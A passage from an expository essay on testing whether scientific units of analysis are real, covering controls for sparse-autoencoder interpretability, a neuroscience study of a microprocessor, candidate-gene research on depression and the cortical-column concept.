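- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that decide when a latent becomes active are random. Training can adjust only the activation threshold and the directions.
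- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity to the starting point must stay at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

They trained the handicapped SAEs alongside ordinary ones on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them on four tests. The best handicapped version came close to the ordinary SAE on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). On explained variance, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average, it scored 0.79 against 0.85.

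Sparse probing measures how well a single latent can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, with 0.5 as the chance level. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact without changing others. For example, after a swap between Paris and Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

The results for one common design, called BatchTopK, show that no single handicapped version kept up on everything:

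| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the most surprising of these because it did well even though its latents could turn by at most 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any of its 73,728 latents being able to reach a particular true feature is below $10^{-315}$, assuming that features are equally likely to point anywhere, which may be wrong. It may have done well because its encoder learned to pick useful combinations from a very large set of random directions. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will also track sentiment by luck,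 which may explain the probing scores.

The claim that the baselines "match" ordinary SAEs is somewhat too strong. Across two models and three layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. The two decoder baselines also still learn a good deal, because training shapes when each latent is active, and interpretability scores depend on that. In the Frozen Encoder baseline, which removes this learning, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

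The causal editing test is also flawed, because it barely separates a failed SAE from a working one. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing can score about half. A good result on this test is therefore very weak evidence for any unit.

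### A microprocessor with known parts

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a positive control to test the methods of neuroscience. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and the Atari game console, because engineers know exactly how it works. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these carry out a program's instructions. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors in a simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record the activity of every transistor and disable any of them. The "behaviors" they studied were how the chip started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

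The researchers disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest were necessary for some games but not others. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is part of something like an adder, which that game happened to use while it was starting. The usual logic of lesion studies would call it a Donkey Kong transistor, though the chip has no transistors dedicated to a particular game.

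Other standard analyses also produced results that would look publishable for a brain:

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several types | There is one physical type |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | They have no direct connection with its brightness |
| Average activity of each region | Regions have their own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
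| Whether one region's past activity predicts another's | The accumulator, which holds results, does not affect the registers in Pitfall | It does affect them |
| Finding patterns shared by all transistors | Some patterns follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

The last method picked out real signals, and the predictive analysis got some of its other connections right. But none of the methods led to adders and registers, the parts an engineer would use to explain the chip. Transistors are real, and damaging one has real effects, but they are too fine a unit for explaining why a game starts. The lesion results gave no indication of this. Jonas and Kording think the results would have meant more if they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation instead of running three whole games, which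 involve too many functions at once.

### Synthetic data with 3,200 features

SAEs are easier to test this way because a researcher can invent the features. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so the SAEs had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

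In the more realistic version, some features appeared about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%.

Unequal frequencies explain part of this gap. With these settings, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature appearances, so an SAE that learns only those can reconstruct much of the data. But when Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, the three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance, and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

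A long list of wrong directions can reconstruct activations well because it covers the space. On a flat sheet with 36 arrows spaced every 10 degrees, any new arrow lies within 5 degrees of one of them, so a single arrow from the list, scaled to the right length, can reproduce it with an error of at most 9% of its length. This works whatever directions the new arrows were built from. In 100 dimensions an SAE has to combine several latents, but it has 3,200 to choose from. Good reconstruction shows that the list covers the activations, but it is weak evidence that the entries are the parts that produced them.

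TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. It uses exactly 20 active latents on every sample, while designs such as BatchTopK can use more on one sample and fewer on another. Korznikov and colleagues think the strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. In the realistic version, one design recovered about five times as many features as the others, but this difference did not show up in explained variance.

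### A language model with known neurons

Synthetic activations don't come from language, and nobody can write a language model by hand from known features. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a compromise, a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, and only the eight most active can fire on any token. The MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known directions, which is the structure SAEs assume.

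These neurons scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.61 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well. One responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

The team then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For every neuron, they found the latent closest to its output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. Random directions would score about 0.24 in a space of this size, so both methods had learned something about the true parts, but 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

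An SAE only has to reconstruct the MLP's output from that same output, so any convenient set of directions will do. A transcoder has to compute the output from the MLP's input, which forces it to learn what turns each neuron on. Korznikov and colleagues credit this difference for the transcoder's better result. The transcoder kept its lead when they gave it a different number of active latents or a different rule for choosing them, which suggests that it didn't win because it had the same form as the layer it was copying.

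They also used the model to test whether compression produces polysemantic neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the original ones, and one of them combined parts of the body with expressions of time. This shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons in a language model, but not that it causes them in commercial models.

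The Sparse Transformer's neurons are its true parts in the sense that the model computes with them. The evidence that they are also meaningful is a hand inspection of 20 neurons and the automated interpretability score, which Heap and colleagues found can be high for a random network. The comparison with ordinary models makes the score more convincing here, but using these neurons to validate the score would be circular.

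### What a failed control counts against

Korznikov and colleagues describe their frozen baselines as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues say much the same about random transformers. This seems right for negative controls, since a failed control shows that a measurement is unreliable, not that its result is false. If a bathroom scale reads 70 kilograms with nobody on it, the scale is broken, but someone it showed as 70 kilograms yesterday may really weigh that much.

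The strength of a score as evidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{score this high} \mid \text{the latents are real parts})}{P(\text{score this high} \mid \text{they are not})}$$

If SAEs with meaningless latents reach the same score nine times out of ten, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and the score should barely change anyone's mind. A failed negative control therefore takes away support for a unit without refuting it. A better metric may restore that support, and the entropy measure is a modest example. But if one metric after another fails to separate the real units from random ones, the problem is more likely to be the unit than the metrics. The disappointing results of SAEs on practical tasks are separate evidence.

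Positive controls can be more damaging. The synthetic data certainly contained the features, and most of the SAE designs missed them. This is evidence against SAE latents as a guide to features, but not against features as the unit of analysis. Someone who believes in features could switch to transcoders or a stricter kind of SAE.

Toy data may be unlike real activations. For instance, the synthetic features occurred independently of each other, while real ones surely don't. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, but correlations might give an SAE extra clues. More convincingly, they repeated the test on an independent benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.64, while the other three scored between 0.31 and 0.44.

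Success on toy data is weaker evidence about how SAEs will perform on a real model than failure is. TopK had near-perfect recovery in the simplest test, but on real activations from Gemma, handicapped versions of it were again competitive with the ordinary one. Its toy result is therefore no reason to trust its latents in a language model. Failure is stronger evidence because the researchers had given the SAEs everything they are supposed to need.

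Jonas and Kording similarly see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains than on the chip. The chip should be easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and is open to any experiment. They acknowledge that a brain is not a processor and that readers should be careful about generalizing from one to the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 randomized versions of a network are enough for a basic test, so limited compute is a weak reason to skip controls. If the real network were no better than the randomized ones, it would beat all 20 with a probability of 1 in 21, or just under 5%. A researcher can randomize a single layer, rotate the activations or shuffle the labels, often without retraining the model. Each of these controls rules out a different explanation. According to the paper, beating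 a random network is still only a minimal requirement, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well.

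## Watching what happens to effects as samples grow

Controls test a method before researchers rely on it, but accumulating results can also reveal a bad unit. If a unit has the effect that the first studies reported, estimates from larger samples should stay near the original value. If they keep shrinking, the effect either never existed or is too small for the unit to explain much by itself. This happened in genetic research on depression, and researchers argued about it for more than 15 years.

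### The serotonin transporter gene

Depression runs in families. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (Flint and Kendler, 2014) gives its heritability as 37%. This figure, from twin studies, estimates how much of the variation in risk between people is due to genetic differences. In the 1990s nobody could afford to search the whole genome for those differences, so researchers tested candidate genes, which they chose because a biological story suggested a link with depression.

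The favorite was SLC6A4, the gene for the serotonin transporter. This protein carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells after they release it, and antidepressants such as Prozac block the transporter. People differ in 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA beside the gene. The short version lacks 44 of the long version's DNA letters and makes cells produce less of the transporter. This difference was also easy to measure with the equipment of the time.

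This was a reasonable guess, but the argument from drugs was weak. Aspirin relieves headaches by blocking an enzyme, but that doesn't mean people with headaches inherited an unusual version of that enzyme. The first studies compared the DNA of depressed and healthy people and got inconsistent results.

In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues proposed an explanation: the short version causes depression only in people under stress. They studied 847 New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since early childhood. They counted stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, such as losing a job or a home, and assessed depression at 26. The gene made no significant difference by itself. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short copy were depressed, against 17% of those with two long copies.

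It was a careful study. People with a genetic tendency to depression might also get into more stressful situations, so the events might only be a sign of their genes. To test this, Caspi and colleagues checked whether events after age 21 were linked in the same way to depression at 18 or 21, and they were not. Reports from people who knew the participants well showed the same pattern as the participants' own answers. But only 29 people had two long copies and four or more events, so the 17% represents about five people.

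Caspi and colleagues also speculated that disorders like depression might come from a few genes whose effects depend on the environment rather than from many genes with small effects. If so, the single gene was a good unit of analysis, and earlier studies had failed only because they ignored stress. The paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018.

Flint and Kendler report that by 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, in more than 1,500 articles. They had done meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, for 26 of the genes. Seven of those 26 had a nominally significant result, meaning a p-value below 0.05 with no correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce one or two if each gene had a single meta-analysis, but many had several, and a gene counted if any of them was significant.

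### What a small study can find

Geneticists measure these effects with odds ratios. The odds of depression are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. If each copy of a variant multiplies the odds by 1.05, one copy raises a 10% risk to about 10.4%. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

Suppose a variant has a true odds ratio of 1.05, and a study compares 500 depressed people with 500 healthy ones. The variant has a frequency of 0.43, the figure Flint and Kendler list for 5-HTTLPR. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so each group has 1,000 copies, of which about 430 are the variant and 570 are not. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance, is

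$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{430} + \frac{1}{570} + \frac{1}{430} + \frac{1}{570}} \approx 0.09$$

A result is significant at the usual 5% level if the logarithm of the estimated odds ratio is more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.177, from zero. This requires an estimated odds ratio above 1.19 or below 0.84. The true odds ratio is 1.05, and its logarithm is only 0.049. The study's power, or probability of finding a significant effect, is therefore about 8%.

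The variant actually raises the odds by 5%, but in this study an estimated increase must be at least 19% to be significant. Every significant result therefore exaggerates the size of the effect, and about one in 14 also has the wrong sign, making the variant look protective.

The table shows how this changes with larger samples. The last two columns give the average estimate among studies that found a significant increase in risk.

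| Cases (with as many controls) | Smallest significant increase (odds ratio) | Power if the true odds ratio is 1.05 | Average significant estimate, true odds ratio 1.05 | Average significant estimate, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.19 | 8% | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 2,000 | 1.09 | 19% | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 68% | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 50,000 | 1.02 | Nearly 100% | 1.05 | 1.02 |

With 500 cases, the significant estimates look the same whether the variant has a small effect or none. Either way, they shrink as samples grow, so shrinkage alone doesn't show that an effect is false. The test is whether they level off above 1.

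A study would need about 13,500 cases and as many controls to reach the conventional 80% power in this example. Real studies were far smaller. Duncan and Keller reviewed 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and environment from 2000 to 2009 and found a median sample of 345 people, although detecting an interaction usually takes more people than detecting a direct effect. Flint and Kendler calculated that detecting the average odds ratio in the meta-analyses of depression, 1.15, would take more than 3,000 cases. Only six of the meta-analyses had that many, and two of those six were significant.

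### Meta-analyses that disagreed

Pooling studies did not settle whether 5-HTTLPR interacts with stress. Munafò, Risch, Karg, Sharpley, Bleys and their colleagues reached opposite conclusions from overlapping sets of studies.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | People | Did it find the interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munafò, 2009 | 5 | 2,999 | No |
| Risch, 2009 | 14 | 14,250 | No |
| Karg, 2011 | 54 | 40,749 | Yes |
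| Sharpley, 2014 | 81 | About 55,000 | Yes |
| Bleys, 2018 | 51 | 51,449 | Yes, with an odds ratio of 1.18 |

Risch's group obtained the original data from ten of the 14 studies it analyzed and applied the definitions of the 2003 paper. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's summary, *Much touted depression risk gene may not add to risk after all*, stressful events were strongly associated with depression, but the gene had no effect either alone or in combination with stress. Discover's *Scientist Smackdown* reported at the time that Caspi and Moffitt disputed the analysis. Other critics pointed out that the analysis left out most of the published studies, including all those on childhood maltreatment.

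Karg and colleagues included nearly every study. They had no raw data for many of them, so they combined p-values. When they restricted their method to the studies Risch had used, the interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.11). So the two groups disagreed mainly because they chose different studies.

Among Karg's 54 studies, 13 of the 15 with fewer than 200 people found at least partial support for the interaction, while five of the six with more than 2,000 people found none. Selective publication would produce this pattern, since a small study that finds nothing is easy to abandon and a large one usually gets published anyway. Duncan and Keller saw the same problem across psychiatry. In their review, 96% of first reports of an interaction were significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones.

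Defenders of the interaction argued that the small studies might instead have measured stress better and found a real effect that the large ones missed. Many of the small studies were of people who had all gone through the same severe event, such as a stroke or, in a study of 23 people, a broken hip. The large studies often used questionnaires about many different events. Which explanation was right could not be determined from the published results, because study size and the quality of measurement varied together.

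### Testing the stress defense

Gonda, Hullam and colleagues (2018) defended the candidate-gene approach in *Significance of risk polymorphisms for depression depends on stress exposure*, using data from 1,682 people in Budapest and Manchester. They tested variants in seven candidate genes and concluded that none mattered in people with little recent stress, while several did in people with moderate or high stress. Their model explained 6.1% of the variation in depression and anxiety without the genes and their interactions with stress, and 8.7% with them. But only 237 people were in the high-stress group, and 5-HTTLPR was one of the weaker variants.

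*Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (Culverhouse et al., 2018) reported a much larger test in the same year. Culverhouse and colleagues invited every group with suitable data to take part, whether or not it had published. They published their plan before starting, and each group ran the same analysis program on its own data. The 31 datasets included 38,802 people. None of the planned analyses found a significant interaction after correction for multiple tests. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, reports the study's interaction odds ratio for childhood maltreatment and lifetime depression as 1.05 for each short copy (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21).

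Culverhouse and colleagues also had two positive controls, being female and experiencing stress, which are both known to raise the risk of depression. Their main analyses detected both effects easily. Two small analyses of young adults gave nominally significant interactions, but in those analyses stress seemed to protect people from depression, so the data were probably flawed. The study did not rule out a modest interaction, because its confidence interval includes the 1.18 that Bleys and colleagues found.

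In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the candidate-gene program as a whole. They identified the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for depression, and used data from 621,214 people, with 62,138 to 443,264 in each analysis. For 16 of the genes, they identified one variant that most studies had used. They tested each variant against eight measures of depression, and tested its interactions with childhood, adult and recent trauma, poverty, and depression that followed a stressful event.

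Of the 16 variants, one had a significant direct effect on one measure of depression. Each copy of one version of the COMT gene lowered the severity score by 1.7%, and a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect an effect that small reliably. None of the variants interacted significantly with stress. Childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by 1.66, but its interaction with 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.99.

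To address the complaint about measurement, they ran a simulation that replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma with coin tosses. Even then, they would almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people would have an even chance of detecting. Their evidence is weaker for 5-HTTLPR, which they inferred from nearby DNA instead of measuring, although the inference was about 92% accurate or better when they could check it.

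Border and colleagues also used other genes as a negative control. As a set, the 18 candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than the rest of the genome. One candidate, the dopamine receptor gene DRD2, was strongly associated with depression in one dataset but not in the other. After two decades of biological reasoning, researchers had therefore chosen genes about as well as they would have at random.

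### From single genes to thousands of variants

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests variants across the whole genome without choosing any genes beforehand. Because people inherit neighboring stretches of DNA together, a few hundred thousand measured variants can stand in for most of the common ones. Researchers usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million tests. At that threshold, a study would need about 68,000 cases and as many controls to have an 80% chance of detecting the variant in the worked example.

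The first nine GWAS of depression found nothing convincing. Flint and Kendler argued that these null results were still informative, because the largest study, with 9,240 cases, had about a 90% chance of detecting any common variant with an odds ratio of 1.2. The candidate genes with significant results had an average odds ratio of 1.35, so the GWAS should have found them if those estimates were right. Flint and Kendler predicted that finding the first reliable variant would take about 10,000 cases if the genetics of depression resembled that of height, and more than 50,000 if it resembled that of body weight.

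Larger samples did produce results. A 2018 GWAS with 135,458 cases found 44 regions of the genome, and its strongest variant had an odds ratio of only 1.044. A 2019 study found 102 variants. In 2025 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium reported 697 associations from 688,808 people with depression and about 4.4 million without it. Border and colleagues had checked the top 16 variants from an earlier GWAS in separate data, and three passed the threshold they set for the candidates. Because the effects were so small, they had expected between two and seven to pass.

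Since no single variant predicts much, geneticists add them up in a polygenic score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j b_j x_j$$

Here x_j is the number of copies of variant j a person has, and b_j is the logarithm of the variant's estimated odds ratio. A person with two copies of a variant whose b_j is 0.04, one copy of a variant whose b_j is 0.03 and no copies of a third has a score of 0.11, which multiplies the odds of depression by about 1.12. Real scores can use hundreds of thousands of variants. The 2025 scores explained at most 5.8% of the variation in risk among people of European ancestry, so even the sum predicts one person's risk poorly.

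Most of the heritable variation in depression probably lies in variants too weak to find individually. Researchers can estimate their combined contribution by checking whether people with depression share more common variants with each other than with healthy people. Flint and Kendler cite estimates of 21% and 30%, more than half of the heritability estimated from twin studies.

Boyle, Li and Pritchard proposed the "omnigenic model" in 2017 to explain this pattern. In their model, a few "core" genes affect a disease directly, but genes regulate each other through such dense networks that almost every gene active in the relevant cells slightly influences the core genes. Most of the heritability would then come from genes with no special connection to the disease. Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that nobody had shown that core genes exist for most diseases, and that many different combinations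 of variants may lead to the same diagnosis. Liu, Li and Pritchard later defined a core gene as one that affects the disease without acting through the regulation of other genes, which made the proposal easier to test but did not settle the dispute.

On either view, an association between a gene and depression is little evidence that the gene is important. Flint and Kendler note that about 18,000 genes are active in the brain and that thousands of variants probably contribute to depression, so some of the candidates may well have real but tiny effects. Neil Risch similarly said in UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009) that the more factors contribute to a behavior, the less likely any one of them is to stand out.

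### Signs that were visible by 2013

Effects shrank as samples grew. For a variant in the gene MTHFR, the meta-analyses that Flint and Kendler list gave an odds ratio of 1.20 with 875 cases, 1.14 with 1,280 and 1.02 with 3,341, though another meta-analysis with 1,222 cases gave 0.96. A study would need about 250,000 cases to reliably detect an odds ratio of 1.02.

Two studies in Karg's collection found that the long version of 5-HTTLPR made people more sensitive to stress, the opposite of the 2003 result. Three others had mixed results that partly showed the same reversal. Occasional reversals are normal when statistical power is low, but frequent ones suggest that the true effect is close to zero.

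Researchers had also retreated from direct genetic effects to interactions between genes and environments. This was legitimate in 2003, since genes can act differently in different environments and the new claim was testable. But each condition added to the claim leaves fewer people to test it on, which lowers statistical power and further inflates the effect sizes in significant results.

Finally, the candidate genes did not stand out in genome-wide searches, which don't select genes in advance. One GWAS team checked 92 variants in 57 candidate genes and found two with p-values below 0.05, when chance would have produced four or five. Another checked 180 candidate genes and found none significant after correction. This was the most informative of the four signs, because a GWAS tests the favored genes and all the others in the same people, and researchers have no reason to publish only the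 results for the favored ones.

### A hypothesis that kept narrowing

The conditions continued to multiply. A 2015 paper, *5-HTTLPR and use of antidepressants after colorectal cancer*, suggested that the interaction might exist only at certain ages, for certain kinds of stress, in one sex or in some types of depression. Delli Colli, Borgi and colleagues (2022) added timing in *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*. They pooled 22 studies and found the interaction only for chronic stress (odds ratio 1.43), and only when researchers assessed depression within a year of the stress ending. They explained that the short version makes people more changeable, so carriers both become depressed and recover more easily.

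The revised theory conflicts with part of the original evidence. Caspi and colleagues had reported that the short version of the gene increased the risk of depression at ages 18 to 26 in people whose families had mistreated them before age 11, which is many years after the mistreatment, not one year. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that repeated revisions that only protect a theory from its failures were a sign that a research program was in decline.

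Many researchers kept testing single genes anyway. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) found 141 such studies from July 2012 to March 2019. The studies reported significant results for 172 variants, but only 13 of these had confirmation from at least two studies. 69% of the studies did not describe a power analysis.

Researchers kept studying candidate genes after Border and colleagues published. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between FoxO1, A2M, and TGF-β1, Environmental Factors, and Major Depressive Disorder*, looked for interactions between three candidate genes and the environment. Alam, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, compared 400 patients in Pakistan with 232 healthy people. In 2023, *HTR1A, TPH2, and 5-HTTLPR Polymorphisms*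 tested the transporter gene again, in people receiving treatment for hepatitis C.

*Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a candidate-gene study from 2023, drew the opposite lesson from its own data, concluding that its results supported the shift away from such studies. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review of how genes and exercise interact, still covers candidate genes but considers it unlikely that any one common variant interacts strongly and reliably with exercise.

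### Was the sample too small or the unit wrong?

One could reasonably object that genetics had a problem with sample size here and not with its unit. If Caspi and colleagues had studied 100,000 people in 2003, researchers would probably have abandoned the serotonin transporter gene within a few years. Geneticists also still study genes, and routinely try to work out which gene each GWAS result acts through.

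Larger samples would have ended the candidate-gene program. If sample size had been the only problem, the 18 candidate genes should have shown effects that were small but stronger than those of other genes. They did not, which counts against the choice of genes. Of the three problems that produce the same symptoms, this was a false hypothesis. By itself, the failure of these genes leaves open whether some other gene would have worked.

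The GWAS results mostly ruled out that possibility for common variants. Depression is 37% heritable, but the strongest variant in a study of 135,458 cases raised the odds by only about 4%, so no single common variant would have explained much about who becomes depressed. Rare variants with larger effects may exist, but Flint and Kendler had little hope of finding them. By contrast, a single gene is a useful unit for studying Alzheimer's disease, where one copy of a common version of the gene APOE roughly triples the risk in people of European ancestry.

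The single gene was therefore the wrong unit for explaining differences in the risk of depression, though it is still a good unit for explaining how cells make the serotonin transporter. Antidepressants block that transporter regardless of which version of 5-HTTLPR a patient has. As with Benzer's mutants, whether the gene is the right unit depends on what researchers use it for.

Depression itself may also be a poor unit. Flint and Kendler consider the possibility that the diagnosis covers two disorders with different genetic causes. In a sample with equal numbers of each, a variant that affected only one would appear to have about half its true effect. Twin studies give this idea some support, because they suggest that the genetic influences on depression in men and women only partly overlap. Border and colleagues repeated their tests on severe, recurrent depression and still found nothing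 for the candidate genes, but there could be subtypes nobody has yet identified. Flint and Kendler estimated that a GWAS of a severe form affecting 0.5% of people could find its first variant with fewer than 20,000 cases, if psychiatrists could work out how to recognize it.

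## Checking whether the same units come back

Depression researchers tested the same genes in more and more people. When an analysis produces its own list of parts, researchers can also rerun it to see whether they get the same list. A part that belongs to the system should not depend on a researcher's arbitrary choices.

To check whether the same units come back, a researcher can change four things, ideally one at a time. A new random seed changes only the starting numbers of the analysis, so any disagreement comes from the method. A new setting, such as a larger SAE, shows whether the units depend on how finely the researcher divides the system. A new dataset shows whether a unit keeps its meaning outside the examples used to name it. A new individual, such as another monkey or a separately trained network, shows whether the unit is typical or unique to one individual.

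### Cortical columns

In the mid-1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells along a vertical path through the cortex responded to the same kind of stimulus, and he called such a group a column. Haueis and Margulies (2026) write in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* that the concept was mainly meant to identify a building block of the mammalian cortex, an anatomically separate module that performs the same computation everywhere.

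The boundaries of columns were a problem from the start. Responses changed abruptly about every 500 micrometers, but stained tissue showed no borders. Mountcastle later proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, whose vertical connections were supposed to be stronger than its horizontal ones. Haueis and Margulies report that 90% of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometers from the minicolumn, which makes it a poor unit by Simon's standard.

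David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found columns in the visual cortex. In macaque monkeys, cells that prefer the left eye and cells that prefer the right eye form alternating stripes about 400 micrometers wide, called ocular dominance columns. One idea was that these columns help the brain compare the two eyes' images to judge depth.

If ocular dominance columns serve a function in vision, animals without them should see less well in some way. Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, reviewed 50 years of research and found no visual ability that seemed to require them. Squirrel monkeys were especially hard to reconcile with the idea, because about 30% of those examined had no columns and some others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex. Comparing squirrel monkeys with each other is more informative than comparing rats with macaques, which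 differ in many other ways.

In *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, Adams and Horton (2006) recorded from single cells in squirrel monkeys. In three animals without columns, 20% of the cells in layer 4C, where most signals from the eyes arrive, still responded to only one eye. Cells can therefore specialize in one eye without forming columns.

The evidence that these monkeys lose nothing is weak. Li, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, note that the main study of depth perception measured brain responses in a single squirrel monkey, and that nobody checked whether it had columns. They used a more sensitive method to look for columns in five more monkeys and found none in layer 4. This confirms that columns can be absent, but not that they vary so much between individuals. The five monkeys may have been related.

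Sometimes a unit seems to be missing because nobody has measured it well enough. Neuroscientists widely believed that mouse visual cortex had no maps of eye preference. Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025), in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, recorded thousands of neurons in each of nine mice and found clusters of neurons, extending through several layers, that responded more to the eye on the same side of the head. Shuffling eye preferences over short distances showed that the clusters came from the fine arrangement of the cells and not from the large-scale layout of the visual cortex.

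Natural variation can also mislead researchers who study the effects of a treatment. Earlier work had suggested that squirrel monkeys develop columns if they grow up with misaligned eyes. Adams and Horton found well-developed columns in five such animals, but some of their 16 normal monkeys had similar ones, so they could not tell whether the misalignment made a difference.

Defenders of the column say it varies for good reasons. Barbas, Zikopoulos and John (2022), in *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*, argue that the layers of the cortex become more elaborate from evolutionarily old areas to newer ones, and that columns vary with them. Najafian, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A theory of cortical map formation in the visual brain*, explain differences between species by how densely nerve fibers from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, sample the visual scene. Denser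 fibers give each point in the scene more cortex, so different kinds of fibers have room to separate. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning* (2017) holds that a repeated functional unit is useful for understanding the cortex whether its borders are sharp or gradual.

These replies account well for differences between areas and species. They account less well for a monkey with columns in only part of its primary visual cortex, unless someone shows that its fibers or layers differ there too. They also weaken the original claim, because if columns appear wherever the fibers are dense enough, they are a product of development and not the universal module that Mountcastle was looking for. Haueis and Margulies accept that columns exist and are useful for studying how the cortex develops, but think the concept has persistently failed as a building block.

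### Matching latents between runs

Comparing two SAEs takes more preparation, because their latents come in no fixed order. Latent 500 in one run has no special connection with latent 500 in the next. Researchers therefore match latents by the cosine similarity of their directions:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Researchers commonly count two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between them.

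*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) matched latents one to one between runs, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) matched each latent with its nearest neighbor in the other run, even if that neighbor already had a match.

Choosing between nearest-neighbor and one-to-one matching can change the result. Suppose one run has latents at 0 and 20 degrees in a plane, and another has latents at 10 and 90 degrees. Both latents in the first run have the 10-degree latent as their nearest neighbor, with a similarity of 0.98, so the runs seem to agree almost completely. One-to-one matching has to pair the 20-degree latent with the 90-degree one, and their similarity is only 0.34. On real SAEs, however, both teams found that the two rules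 gave nearly the same results.

How likely two directions are to agree by chance depends on the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, the similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/√d from zero. For the small language model GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, that is 0.036. The closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction would have a similarity of only about 0.14, so 0.7 is far above what chance would produce. In two dimensions, a random direction has a one in four chance of reaching 0.7.

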